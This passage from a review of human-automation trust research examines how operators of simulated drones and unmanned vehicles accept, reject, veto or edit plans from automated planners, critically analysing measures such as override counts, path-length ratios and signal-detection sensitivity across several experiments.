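The two usual measures of manual control, the number of overrides and the percentage of time spent in manual mode, can rank operators in opposite orders. In a 20-minute mission, an operator who takes over once for ten minutes has one override and spends 50 per cent of the time in manual mode. Another who takes over ten times for 30 seconds each has ten overrides but spends 25 per cent of the time in manual mode. Operators' earlier experience also affects how much they use manual control. In a study by Freedy and colleagues, participants who had started with the worst ground vehicle drove the better ones further by hand than those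 who had started with the best.

Response speed is even harder to interpret. Researchers commonly take a quick decision about a recommendation as a sign of trust, since the operator did not stop to think. They also take a slow reaction to an alarm as a sign of trust, since the operator had stopped paying attention. Ficke and colleagues, however, infer less trust from quick replies to a vehicle's messages. They also count agreeing to a vehicle's request for help as a sign of trust, although an operator who doubts a drone might hurry to help it.

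Researchers can record physiological signals without asking operators questions or waiting for them to make decisions. Kohn and colleagues recommend eye tracking as a supplement to other measures, on the theory that people look less at automation they trust. A related measure is how long operators keep monitoring an aircraft. Kohn and colleagues advise against using skin conductance or heart-rate variability as a main measure. Both respond to stress and workload, so a busy operator who fully trusts the planner could appear distrustful.

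### Why attitude and behaviour disagree

Self-reports and behaviour correlate, and both respond when automation becomes more or less reliable, but Kohn and colleagues found that they do not match closely. This is partly because they capture different steps in Mayer's sequence. A hypothetical operator might rate her trust in the planner at 60 on three different days. She reads most plans on a quiet day, accepts nearly all of them unread on a busy day, and flies by hand on a day when the route crosses a town. A researcher with only the log would conclude that her trust went from moderate to complete to almost none, even though her attitude had not changed.

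Workload and risk explain much of this, since busy operators may accept plans they distrust, and people tend to rely more on themselves when more is at stake. The type of decision also matters. Rejecting one piece of advice commits the operator to little, while taking over an autonomous vehicle means having to run it, so Kohn and colleagues warn that the two decisions may not be comparable. For example, an operator who rejects a tenth of the proposed routes does not necessarily distrust the automation as much as one who takes over a tenth of the flights.

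One recommendation is to combine behavioural measures with self-reports and confirm that they correlate. A weak correlation could mean that one measure is bad, or that both are good but capture different things. Lewis and colleagues cite critics who call trust in automation an unfalsifiable "folk model" because researchers have applied the term to such varied effects. Researchers can answer this criticism by predicting beforehand how the measures will disagree. For example, when extra radio traffic keeps operators busy, they should accept more plans without reading them, but their trust ratings should not rise. If the ratings also rise, they may reflect operators' dependence on the planner, and they lose their value as a separate measure.

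Lewis and colleagues argue that measuring trust is worth the effort only if it predicts operators' behavior better than the automation's reliability alone does. They point out that most studies have compared reliability with use, often without measuring trust, so for many experiments we can't tell whether trust would have improved the prediction.

### Relative expected loss

Freedy, DeVisser and colleagues (2007), in *Measurement of trust in human-robot collaboration*, proposed a measure based on decision analysis that compares the operator's takeovers with the danger of leaving the robot in control. In their companion paper on the ground vehicle, the formula for relative expected loss is:

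REL = (P₁C₁ + P₂C₂ + … + PₙCₙ) / K

Each product PᵢCᵢ is the expected loss from leaving the robot in control during trial i, n is the number of trials, and K is the number of times the operator overrides the robot. The paper does not define P and C separately, but the product makes sense if P is the probability of a failure and C is the loss it would cause.

Suppose that in each of ten trials a robot has a 10 per cent chance of a failure that costs 100 points. The expected loss is 10 points per trial and 100 in total. An operator who overrides the robot 20 times has a REL of 5 (100/20), and one who overrides it twice has a REL of 50 (100/2). A lower REL therefore means more overrides relative to the risk.

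Freedy and colleagues define under-trust as overriding often when the expected loss is low, and over-trust as overriding seldom when it is high. By this standard a takeover is mistaken if the robot was unlikely to do much harm, even if it was in fact about to crash. To find the boundaries of proper trust, they propose having an expert use the system and taking the expert's pattern of overrides as the benchmark. They tried the measure on one participant and plotted expected loss against overrides for each trial. The trials fell into clusters that they labelled over-trust, under-trust and proper trust, but they ran no statistical tests.

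The ratio is undefined for an operator who never overrides, who may be the most trusting of all. It also does not reflect when the takeovers happen. If five trials each have an expected loss of 2 and the other five each have an expected loss of 18, an operator who takes over once in each dangerous trial has a REL of 100/5 = 20, and so does one who takes over once in each safe trial. The plot of separate trials is more useful than the ratio because it avoids this problem.

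Both the ratio and the plot omit the loss from manual control. If leaving the robot alone has an expected loss of 10 points, an operator who would lose 2 points by driving should take over, but one who would lose 20 should not. An expert's overrides are therefore a fair standard only for people who drive about as well as the expert.

### Path length as a sign of trust

In *Quantifying Trust in Human-Robot Interaction for Advanced Air Mobility Systems* (2024), Zanjanpour, Kokate and colleagues at the University of Toronto looked for signs of trust in the routes participants flew. Forty participants, mostly psychology undergraduates, each flew a simulated drone across a map 30 times, with different obstacles each time. The drone started in automatic mode and followed the shortest path found by a standard search algorithm (Dijkstra's). Participants knew that this path was efficient and carried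 some risk of collision, but they could not see it until the run was over. They could pause at any time and switch to manual mode, in which they placed waypoints. Their instructions were to avoid collisions and keep the route short.

The measure is a ratio:

σ′ = length of path flown / length of planned path

Zanjanpour and colleagues measured trust by the ratio of the length of the route the drone flew to the length of the planned route. They interpreted a ratio near 1 as high trust; a cautious detour gives a higher ratio. The ratio tended to fall over the 30 runs (r = −0.23 between ratio and run number), and they concluded that participants' trust had grown.

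The trend is modest, with run number accounting for about 5 per cent of the variation in the ratio (the squared correlation). Zanjanpour and colleagues report a p-value below 10⁻¹², but that figure comes from pooling the runs, and 30 runs by one person are not independent observations.

Practice could produce the same trend. For example, a participant who switches to manual at the start of every run and stays in it might fly 55 units on her first run and 46 on her last, while the planned path is always 42. Her ratio would fall from 1.31 to 1.10 because she had learned how closely she could pass an obstacle, whatever she thought of the autopilot. Participants had ample opportunity to learn this during the experiment, since they had only three demonstration runs beforehand and a coloured bar showed how well they had done on each run. Zanjanpour and colleagues themselves write that users become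 more efficient as they get to know the task.

The problem is made worse because Zanjanpour and colleagues excluded every run flown entirely in automatic mode, on the grounds that there was no interaction to analyse. Those were the runs in which participants relied on the automation most. A participant who trusted the autopilot completely from run 20 onwards would contribute no data after that point. Another might leave the first three runs to the autopilot, see it crash, and fly by hand from then on. Her first three runs would be excluded, her manual flying would improve, and the analysis would show her trust growing even though she had given up on the automation.

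Even if trust did rise, that would not show better calibration, because the shortest path sometimes led to a collision. The share of each run flown in automatic mode would be a more direct measure, and Zanjanpour and colleagues plan to study the use of both modes in later work. A comparison group with no automatic mode would also help. If its ratio fell just as fast, practice alone could explain the result.

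### Good calibration on average, with half the bad plans accepted

Measuring calibration requires a true value to compare trust with. *Predicting Trust Dynamics with Dynamic SEM in Human-AI Cooperation* (2024) describes a test from Okamura, who studied people working with an AI on image recognition in a drone simulator. The test is whether a person's estimate of the AI's probability of success is above or below the true value. Because this probability is an average, an operator can estimate it correctly and still make poor decisions about individual plans.

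In the following invented example, a planner produces 100 plans, of which 80 are good. The operator decides on each one.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good plans | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Bad plans | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 82 | 18 | 100 |

Suppose an operator reviews 100 plans, of which 80 are good and 20 are bad. She accepts 10 of the bad plans, so her misuse rate (the share of bad plans accepted) is 50 per cent. She rejects 8 of the good plans, so her disuse rate (the share of good plans rejected) is 10 per cent. Her reliance would look almost perfectly calibrated if we compared only her overall acceptance rate, 82 per cent, with the planner's accuracy, 80 per cent.

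Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, separates her ability to tell good plans from bad from her general willingness to accept. It assumes that each plan gives her an impression of quality, that good plans make a better impression on average, and that she accepts every plan above some cut-off. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions of good and bad plans, in standard deviations:

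d′ = z(share of good plans accepted) − z(share of bad plans accepted)

d′ = z(0.90) − z(0.50) = 1.28 − 0 = 1.28

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A d′ of zero would mean that she could not tell good plans from bad at all. Two invented colleagues also accept 82 plans each:

| Operator | Good plans accepted | Bad plans accepted | Misuse | Disuse | d′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
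| The operator above | 72 | 10 | 50% | 10% | 1.28 |
| A colleague who barely looks | 66 | 16 | 80% | 17.5% | 0.09 |
| A colleague with a sharp eye | 79 | 3 | 15% | 1.3% | 3.28 |

The three have identical acceptance rates, so an analyst who compared only acceptance with reliability would call them equally well calibrated. They differ in something close to what Lee and See call resolution.

The match between 82 and 80 per cent also depends partly on how good the planner happens to be. If the first operator judges plans the same way whichever planner she uses, she will still accept 90 per cent of good plans and 50 per cent of bad ones. With a planner that is right 95 per cent of the time, she accepts 88 per cent of its plans and appears to undertrust it. With one that is right half the time, she accepts 70 per cent and appears to overtrust it.

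Her cut-off can move while her sensitivity, or ability to tell good plans from bad, stays the same. If a busy shift makes her more lenient and she accepts 95 per cent of good plans, a d′ of 1.28 implies that she now accepts about 64 per cent of bad ones. Disuse has halved and misuse has risen.

To find out why the bad plans got through, the analyst also needs a record of what the operator checked. Suppose the operator opened 12 of the 20 bad plans and rejected ten of those. She caught 83 per cent of the bad plans she read, and eight of her ten mistakes were plans she never opened. More time would help her more than a clearer display. If she had opened all 20 and still accepted ten, the display or her training would more likely be at fault.

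Estimating misuse requires many bad plans. With only 20, the 95 per cent confidence interval for one operator's d′ runs from about 0.6 to 1.9. A planner that is right 99 times in 100 would have to produce about 2,000 plans to yield 20 bad ones. Experimenters usually plant faults to get enough bad plans, but participants then work with a worse planner than the real one, and those who notice have good reason to trust it less.

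## Experiments on accepting or rejecting a proposed plan

In *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments* (2023), Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues had their software suggest both good and bad routes to people directing simulated rescue drones. They logged whether participants checked a route before deciding, and had them rate their trust during the mission.

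### Rescue drones and planted bad routes

The 28 participants included 11 with military service and five who had flown drones or operated their sensors. In the simulation, a tornado had hit Houston, and participants had to find 20 survivors and bring them water, food or medical supplies. Each participant flew four 12-minute missions, two with four drones and two with eight drones over an area about twice as large. Participants directed the drones by placing waypoints, while the system suggested two to four delivery routes at a time.

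A good suggestion sent a drone carrying supplies along a clear path to survivors who needed them. A poor one might send it outside the search area or through a smoke-filled no-fly zone. Blocks of good and poor suggestions alternated every three minutes without announcement, and 15 participants later said they had noticed a difference.

Participants could check a suggested route by clicking on it to see it on the map. They could also accept or reject a whole set without checking it. If they accepted a set this way, the system chose one of its routes at random. If they did nothing for a minute, the set counted as ignored.

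Of the 841 sets, participants checked 81.1 per cent and ignored 4.4 per cent. They rejected 96 sets unread and accepted only 23 unread. (Hartzler and colleagues give the unread share as 13.8 per cent, although 119 sets out of 841 is 14.1 per cent.)

Hartzler and colleagues take accepting a set unread as a sign of high trust and rejecting one unread as a sign of very low trust. Participants did accept more sets unread when their latest trust rating was high. But the interface also made it safer to reject a set unread than to accept it. After a rejection, the drones continued along the routes the participant had drawn, whereas accepting unread sent a drone along a route she had never seen. Even a good suggestion got worse while it waited on the screen, because the system calculated each route from the drone's position at the time, and a drone that had since moved on had to fly back to start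 it. A participant could therefore have a sound reason to reject a route that the experimenters had labelled good.

After checking, participants accepted good suggestions more often than poor ones, with averages of 0.71 and 0.26. Hartzler and colleagues do not say what these averages count. If they are proportions, participants accepted 71 per cent of the good suggestions they checked and 26 per cent of the poor ones. But they may be the number accepted per three-minute block, because the statistics reported with them fit averages over such blocks, and some of the paper's other averages are above 1 and so cannot be proportions. Participants checked about 1.5 sets per block. In that case, if good and poor sets were equally common, participants accepted roughly 47 per cent of the good ones and 17 per cent of the poor ones.

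The sensitivity measure d′ is about 1.2 on the first reading and 0.9 on the second. Either way, participants could tell good routes from bad ones, but far from perfectly, even though the fault was often visible on the map.

The quality of the first block seemed to affect the rest of the mission. When a mission opened with poor suggestions, participants rejected an average of 2.68 good suggestions, compared with 2.05 when it opened with good ones. They also accepted fewer good suggestions, an average of 0.25 compared with 0.68. Hartzler and colleagues interpret this as priming, in which the first suggestions influenced how participants saw the later ones. That would fit the inertia Lee and Moray found in trust.

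There are two reasons for caution. First, the acceptance averages apparently don't all count the same thing. If they did, the overall figure for good suggestions would lie roughly between 0.25 and 0.68, but it is 0.71. Second, in missions that opened with a poor block, the good suggestions came in the second and fourth blocks instead of the first and third. By then participants had found more survivors and may have had their own deliveries under way, which would give them less use for a suggestion whatever they thought of the system.

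Supervising eight drones instead of four had no detectable effect on trust ratings or on responses to the suggestions. Participants found 83 per cent of survivors with eight drones and 91 per cent with four, but they also had more ground to cover with eight. The theory that operators weigh the effort of checking predicts that busy people will check less. This experiment was a weak test, because rated workload rose only from 51 to 57 on a 100-point scale and a new set of suggestions arrived only about every minute and a half. Hartzler and colleagues think their participants checked so much because they had time to.

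### Aids that are right more or less often

Other researchers have given each participant an aid of fixed quality and compared groups. Wilson, Long and colleagues (2021), in *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, recruited 22 US Army drone operators for an hour-long mission in the Army's simulator. While searching for a high-value target, the operators tried out a system that reported the positions of armoured vehicles. They had to look at each position and confirm or deny the sighting. Ten per cent of the reports were false for half of the operators, and 30 per cent were false for the other half.

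The groups did not differ on either of two trust questionnaires, one of which was the checklist by Jian and colleagues, but they did differ on some individual questions. Operators with the more accurate system rated it as more consistent and were more willing to believe it over themselves when they were unsure.

The most likely explanation is that the operators had too little reason to care about the difference. They had orders to verify every report, so they never had to decide whether to accept one without checking it. In ten reports, the two systems would differ by only two false alarms on average. Wilson and colleagues had also planned for 34 operators but ended up with many fewer because of the pandemic. They recorded how operators used the system but report results only for trust, so the experiment does not show whether the less accurate aid led to fewer acceptances.

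Fatigue may have mattered too, since most operators arrived after a duty day of more than 12 hours. Among the most tired, trust in the two systems differed by 5.0 points, compared with 0.4 among the least tired. However, dividing 22 people by three fatigue levels and two systems leaves fewer than four per group on average.

The clearest evidence on reliability comes from a larger experiment, *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), in which 193 novices chose which of two unmanned vehicles should carry out a mission. The software proposed one as Plan A and offered the other as Plan B. It compared them on travel time, fuel and how easily others could discover them, and the weight of each factor changed from mission to mission. Hazards on a vehicle's path, such as thunderstorms, changed its values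 on these factors, and the software sometimes left out a hazard or miscalculated its effect.

Each participant judged 120 proposals. The software was 90 per cent reliable for half of the participants and 65 per cent reliable for the other half. Gegoff and colleagues described the software to the first group as highly reliable and to the second as reasonably reliable, and gave both groups feedback after every decision. The first group trusted its software more (3.14 against 2.30 on a five-point scale) and made correct decisions faster (14.3 against 17.2 seconds). Workload ratings did not differ significantly between the groups.

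More reliable software also made some participants worse at catching mistakes. Participants with the more detailed of two displays rejected 76 per cent of wrong plans from the less reliable software but only 65 per cent of those from the more reliable software. Reliability made no significant difference to this rate among participants with the less detailed display. Gegoff and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment on drone swarms, in which participants with a 90 per cent reliable aid accepted more advice without reading it, and more wrong advice, than those with a 70 per cent reliable one.

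A higher misuse rate need not mean that more bad plans go ahead. If a planner is wrong 10 times in 100 and its operator accepts 35 per cent of the wrong plans, three or four bad plans will fly. If another planner is wrong 35 times in 100 and its operator accepts 24 per cent of the wrong plans, about eight will fly. The better planner is safer, even though its operator is less watchful. Misuse matters more if a reliable planner's rare mistakes are also the most harmful, but the wrong plans in this experiment were all much alike.

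The misuse rates for the more reliable software are also based on few cases. The software gave faulty information on only 12 of the 120 proposals, and Plan A was still the right choice in some of those, so each participant had fewer than 12 chances to catch a wrong plan.

### Who has to act

How operators respond to a proposal may also depend on how much the system does before they answer. In 2002, Ruff and colleagues varied the level of automation and the quality of the decision aid for people supervising up to four simulated aircraft. Cummings and Mitchell report in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that management by consent had significant advantages over manual control in that study and a 2004 follow-up, but that results for management by exception were mixed.

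Cummings and Mitchell's own experiment turned out differently. Twelve people, most of them students or military personnel, supervised four simulated aircraft attacking air-defence targets on a tight schedule. Three people used each of four versions of the software:

- The manual version listed the schedule in a table.
- The passive version drew it as a timeline.
- The active version also predicted when the operator would have too much to do at once, and suggested changes such as moving the time of an attack.
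- The super-active version armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed the action, for which she had up to 30 seconds.

Each participant completed one session with 7 unexpected events and one with 13. With 13 events, people using the active version scored lowest, although it was the closest to management by consent. They kept requesting later attack times, which added to the workload the suggestions were meant to reduce. The display made conflicts 15 minutes away look as certain as those 5 minutes away. The more distant conflicts were much less likely to happen, but participants under pressure treated both alike. Requiring participants' consent did not protect them from poor advice, because they had no good way to tell which advice deserved their attention.

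Sometimes a message cancelled a target, and the operator had to stop the attack on it. Participants failed to do so eight times in all, seven of them in the busier sessions. Those using the super-active version destroyed more cancelled targets than those using the passive and active versions. Cummings and Mitchell suspect automation bias, the tendency not to look for evidence against what a computer proposes. However, the manual group, who had to fire every weapon themselves, also destroyed more cancelled targets than the passive and active groups. Missing messages while busy could explain both groups' mistakes without automation bias.

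None of these differences in mistaken attacks was statistically significant, and the effect of automation on overall scores was marginal (p = 0.076). With three people in each group, one unusually good or bad operator could change the ranking. In the longer report on the same experiment, *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), management by exception gave the best performance on several measures despite the mistaken attacks. A mission planner that saves time on most plans could have the same drawback if a few of its actions can't be undone.

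The later *Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) compared the same 41 adults at four levels of automation. About half had never used a drone. Four simulated drones photographed people on the ground, and participants marked each person as a friend, an enemy or neutral. They then chose the route with no enemies on it for a convoy. Although the decisions concerned labels rather than flight plans, participants faced the same choice between accepting a proposal and replacing it. The software labelled about 92 per cent of targets correctly, and participants knew it was right roughly nine times in ten.

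| Condition | What the participant does | Correct targets | Workload (0–100) | Wrong convoy route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manual | Chooses the label unaided | 84.3% | 61.2 | 4 of 41 |
| Advice | Sees a suggested label, then chooses one | 85.0% | 60.8 | 0 of 41 |
| Consent | Confirms or changes a label already filled in | 89.1% | 54.0 | 1 of 41 |
| Veto | Changes a label after the software has applied it, if she wishes | 88.5% | 52.6 | 2 of 41 |

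Participants were significantly more accurate and had a significantly lower workload under consent and veto than under manual control and advice. The comparison between advice and consent is the most useful for understanding plan acceptance. In both, participants opened an event and read the label the drone suggested. The main difference was that under consent the form already had that label selected, which saved them a step. This small change lowered workload by almost seven points and raised accuracy by four percentage points.

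A preselected answer helps when the software is usually right. It also means that an acceptance rate partly measures the design of the form.

In the veto condition, participants left more of the software's wrong labels uncorrected than in any other condition. Rebensky and colleagues suggest that participants became complacent. Participants also had the least prompting to check the labels in this condition, because the software moved each target straight to a list of solved cases. This gave the software more freedom than management by exception usually does, since it acted first and participants could only correct it afterwards.

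Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But Rebensky and colleagues had removed six people as outliers because they had extreme scores on trust or on taking photographs by hand, which the researchers treated as a sign of distrust. People with extreme trust or distrust are the most likely to misuse or disuse automation, so the analysis may understate both problems. Each mission also contained only two wrong labels, too few to measure how well each participant caught them.

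Experienced pilots may handle proposals differently from students. In *Experimental Evaluation of Mission-Planning Support in Multi-User Manned-Unmanned Teaming Applications*, Roth and Schulte (2022) tested ten military helicopter pilots with an average of almost 2,500 flight hours. Each pilot commanded three drones that scouted for the helicopter. When ground troops asked to borrow a drone, the pilot had to fit the request into the plan. In some missions the pilot did this unaided, and in others a planning agent offered either a range of workable solutions or the single one it rated best, which the pilot could confirm or modify.

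The pilots took an average of 25 seconds to deal with a request unaided, 18 seconds with several proposed solutions and 17 seconds with one. Workload, on a scale from 0 to 6, was 2.05 unaided, 2.30 with several solutions and 1.80 with one. Roth and Schulte often saw pilots switch back and forth between the solutions, and each switch changed the map they had to read. Part of the time saved with the agent may be due to the buttons being closer together than when pilots planned unaided.

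Partway through each mission, Roth and Schulte stopped the simulation and had the pilots mark the drones' positions on an empty map. The pilots were less accurate when they had received a single proposal, and they drew larger areas of uncertainty around each drone. Roth and Schulte think that people remember a plan better if they have worked through the reasons for it. If so, an operator who quickly accepts a good plan could be less able to judge the next one, because she may no longer know where her aircraft are. Roth and Schulte describe their results as trends that did not reach significance. They also give no acceptance rates, so readers cannot tell whether pilots accepted poor proposals.

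A NASA simulation shows how a proposed plan can help an operator who hasn't noticed that she needs a new one. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems*, Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues had ten certified drone pilots supervise four small drones mapping a wildfire. In some trials one drone's battery drained too fast, and in others worsening weather threatened all four. The pilots could respond with one of a short menu of "plays", ready-made sets of actions such as returning a drone to base. In half the trials, an assistant warned of the rising risk and preselected a play for the affected drones.

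Without the assistant, two of the ten pilots responded to the battery problem and five to the weather. With it, all ten responded to both. Nine followed its recommendations, and the tenth acted before a recommendation arrived. Half the pilots previewed a play before running it. In the weather trials, those who responded took an average of 34 seconds with the assistant and 67 without it. Workload and trust ratings hardly changed.

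The assistant clearly helped pilots notice problems. The acceptance rate of nine out of ten is less informative. The scenarios Dulchinos and colleagues describe contained no wrong recommendations, so the log would have been the same whether a pilot weighed each play carefully or just pressed the preselected button.

### Whether reasons help people tell good plans from bad

Designers often try to improve these decisions by showing more of a planner's reasoning. Researchers call this transparency, and many use a model with three levels. Level 1 displays show the system's planned actions, level 2 adds the reasons for them, and level 3 adds the predicted outcomes and their uncertainty.

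More information could help an operator tell good plans from bad, or it could just make every plan look more convincing. Suppose an operator accepts 80 per cent of good plans and 40 per cent of bad ones. A display that only made her readier to accept plans might raise these figures to 90 and 57 per cent, leaving her d′, a measure of how well she distinguishes good plans from bad, at 1.1. A display that improved her judgement might raise acceptance of good plans to 90 per cent and lower acceptance of bad ones to 25 per cent, for a d′ of about 2. An experimenter who reported only the ten-point rise in acceptance of good plans could not tell these displays apart.

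Gegoff and colleagues compared two displays. The less detailed one used bars to show the software's final score for each vehicle on travel time, discoverability and fuel. The more detailed one also showed which hazards the software had included and how much each had added to or subtracted from the score. If the software had left out a thunderstorm, the storm's symbol was missing from the bar.

With the more detailed display, correct decisions took 13.5 seconds instead of 18.0, and workload fell from 57.6 to 53.0 on a 100-point scale. The rate of correct acceptances, which Gegoff and colleagues call hits, rose from 88 to 94 per cent. Correct rejections and trust did not change significantly.

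At first sight, this is a modest improvement in discrimination, since people who had only become more agreeable should have accepted more wrong plans too. Gegoff and colleagues go further and conclude that transparency removed the extra disuse caused by unreliable software, because hits fell with the less reliable software only when participants had the less detailed display.

That conclusion depends on an unusual definition of a hit. Participants had to choose Plan A when it was right and also say correctly whether the software's information was accurate. Someone who accepted the right plan but did not notice that the software had left out a thunderstorm did not score a hit. The less reliable software gave faulty information on 42 proposals, compared with 12 for the more reliable software, so participants had more chances to lose a hit this way. The detailed display may therefore have helped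 people find errors in the calculation without making them accept more right plans, which is what less disuse would mean.

Earlier experiments give somewhat stronger evidence of better discrimination. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments published up to January 2021. In six, participants responded to proposals. Their tasks included choosing a vehicle for a search, checking a drone's mission plan against its constraints, resolving air traffic conflicts and diverting airliners to another airport.

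Mercado and colleagues in 2016, and Stowers and colleagues later, had people defend a military base with air, land and sea vehicles, using one of two plans from a software agent. Van de Merwe and colleagues review two base-defence experiments. In one, correct acceptances and correct rejections both increased as the display showed more of the agent's reasoning. The other also found more correct responses. Better discrimination between right and wrong plans should increase both correct acceptances and correct rejections, while a general tendency to agree would not.

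The benefits were less consistent for decision time. More information made little difference to response time in one base-defence experiment and slowed responses in the other, but pilots in a joint helicopter and drone mission evaluated proposals faster with it. Gegoff and colleagues think their participants were quicker because their display used symbols and bars, whereas earlier displays relied more on text. Most of the reviewed experiments that measured workload found that transparency left it unchanged or reduced it. In one experiment that found an increase, the researchers attributed it to the extra reading.

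Transparency does not always improve decisions. Gegoff and colleagues cite an experiment in which transparency made people use automation less accurately because they became more inclined to agree with it. In their own experiment, participants accepted about the same share of wrong plans from the more reliable software with the more detailed display (35 per cent) as with the less detailed one (33 per cent). They may have looked at the extra information less closely because the software was usually right, or looked at it without understanding it. The researchers could not separate these explanations because they did not record where participants looked. Hiding the reasons until a participant clicked on them, as Hartzler and colleagues did with routes, would help to show which explanation is right.

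The kind of error also matters. Participants in Gegoff and colleagues' experiment could spot a thunderstorm that the planner had left out because the map and a list of alerts showed every storm. A real planner may leave out something that appears on none of its displays. In the invented mission with a crowd in the village, a fully transparent planner would show a calculation in which every number was correct. The operator would notice the missing penalty only if she already knew about the crowd. If she didn't, seeing the calculation might make the plan more convincing.

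Professional operators might be better at noticing what a planner has left out, but few experiments have tested them. Van de Merwe and colleagues found that 12 of the 17 experiments they reviewed used people without expertise in the task, typically students or local residents.

### Planners that learn or write their own reasons

The aids in these experiments were scripts, fixed rules or programs that searched for the best-scoring plan. None of the experimenters tested a planner that had learned from data or was built on a large language model. The closest was NASA's assistant, which sent warnings through a chat window and answered when a pilot typed "why", but its messages were scripted. Several pilots told Dulchinos and colleagues they would prefer to see the reasons without asking.

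Some of the findings should apply to newer planners. Accepting a preselected answer saves effort whatever produced it, and operators will probably check less if a planner has been right for a long time. The findings on transparency are less certain to apply. The detailed display in Gegoff and colleagues' experiment showed the numbers the software had used, so operators could see signs of a mistake in the calculation. A language model could write a fluent justification for a route that doesn't accurately describe how it chose the route. If operators judged the plan by the quality of the writing, giving reasons could make them more likely to accept both right and wrong plans.

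To test whether a language model's written reasons affect how often operators accept wrong routes, an experimenter could plant wrong routes among the model's proposals and show the reasons to only some of the operators.

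## Experiments on editing the plan or the planner's goals

An operator who dislikes one part of a plan can often change that part and keep the rest. Between about 2010 and 2013, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied how people do this in the simulator that Clare used, OPS-USERS (Onboard Planning System for UVs Supporting Expeditionary Reconnaissance and Surveillance). The participants were mostly students and young researchers, and all worked with the same type of planner.

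### A planner that looks four waypoints ahead

One operator supervises four simulated vehicles: a fixed-wing aircraft, a rotary-wing aircraft, a boat and an armed aircraft. The vehicles search an area for moving targets. When they find one, the operator labels it as hostile, friendly or unknown and gives it a priority. The vehicles then track the hostile targets until she approves a missile launch. A command centre also sends her orders, intelligence and questions through a chat window.

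*The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* (Cummings, How and colleagues, 2012) describes the planner as an optimiser that assigns tasks by auction. Each vehicle bids on a task according to how much the task would raise its own plan's score. The highest bidder gets the task, and the bidding repeats until no two vehicles claim the same one. With four vehicles and ten tasks, this takes less than a second.

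The planner is weaker at searching. A vehicle with time to spare compares possible paths and takes the one most likely to reveal new targets. The number of paths grows exponentially with their length, so in the 2012 experiment each vehicle planned only four waypoints ahead. It might therefore keep sweeping nearby ground while a distant corner that the operator could see on her map stayed unsearched.

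The operator can create a search task in the corner, which then competes with the other tasks in the auction. She can also request a new schedule at any time, even if the software hasn't signalled a better one. She can try to force an unassigned task into the plan and, in some versions, change the weights. If a forced task would break a time or fuel limit, or displace something more important, it becomes unassigned again. She can't assign a task to a particular vehicle.

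### Prompts that most operators did not follow

Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, tested how often the software should prompt operators to look at a new plan. Thirty-one people each flew three ten-minute missions, in which a light and a sound announced a new plan every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. The software could produce a plan about every ten seconds, but the experimenters held each one back until the next prompt was due.

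Only nine of the 31 operators reliably looked at the new plans when prompted. The other 22 ignored the prompts or followed them some of the time. Cummings, Clare and Hart found that when operators ignored the prompts and replanned rapidly at their own pace, their workload rose and the vehicles performed worse. The nine who followed the prompts were busy for an average of 44 per cent of the mission, well below the 70 per cent overload threshold in Clare's model.

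The nine operators who followed the prompts to replan still changed about a third of the schedules they looked at. They agreed more with the timing of the prompts than with the plans themselves. Counting every edited plan as a sign of distrust would therefore have misclassified some of the most cooperative operators.

The experimenters assigned the prompting rates, but participants decided whether to follow the prompts. The nine played more video games than average, and none had military experience. Poor performance was associated with negative attitudes towards unmanned aircraft. Ignoring the prompts may have caused the extra workload, or people who were already struggling may have stopped paying attention to the prompts. A fair test would assign some people to follow the prompts and others to replan when they liked.

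### Where human guidance helped

Cummings, How and colleagues compared the nine with one "obedient" operator to find out what the nine had added. The obedient operator opened the scheduling screen at every prompt, accepted every plan unchanged and never created a search task unprompted. The 27 obedient missions, nine at each prompting rate, show roughly what the planner could do by itself.

| Measure | Nine guiding operators compared with the obedient one |
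| --- | --- |
| Targets found | More at every prompting rate, by over 20% and up to 50% |
| Area searched | Up to 30% more with prompts every 30 or 45 seconds; no significant difference at 120 seconds |
| Time spent tracking known targets | No measurable improvement |
| Hostile targets destroyed | No significant difference |

The 50 per cent gain is the largest difference on one of four measures. People may have helped most with searching because the planner was short-sighted there. Tracking requires fast calculations about several moving objects, and the planner already tracked targets between 79 and 99 per cent of the time.

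Some of the gain in area searched may come from a poor baseline. The obedient operator's vehicles covered more ground when prompts were less frequent. Cummings, How and colleagues think this is because vehicles search only in their spare time, and a longer wait for the next plan delays the tasks that would fill it. At the faster rates, then, the human operators were partly making up for a schedule that suited the planner badly. Slowing the prompts to one every 120 seconds would have closed the gap in area searched without any human guidance, but not the gap in targets found.

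The larger problem is that the comparison included only the nine operators who had performed significantly better than the other 22. It shows what operators can add when they work well with this planner, not what an average recruit would add. The nine did no measurable harm on any of the four measures. Cummings, Clare and Hart reported harm from operators who replanned rapidly against the prompts, but the comparison excluded those operators.

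In a later experiment that included everyone, Clare had 48 people fly two 20-minute missions each and compared the results with a single obedient mission that covered 56.2 per cent of the area. Participants covered 63.0 per cent on average, a relative gain of 12 per cent, and the best mission reached 85.0 per cent. But 16 of the 96 missions covered less ground than the obedient one. Some of these may have fallen short by chance, since the benchmark was a single mission whose result could have been slightly higher or lower. Even so, an average gain of 12 per cent is a more realistic figure for untrained people than the best results of a selected third.

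Neither comparison separates the effect of editing schedules from the effect of adding search tasks, because the obedient operator did neither and the others did both. The gain might have come almost entirely from the added search tasks.

### Changing what the planner aims for

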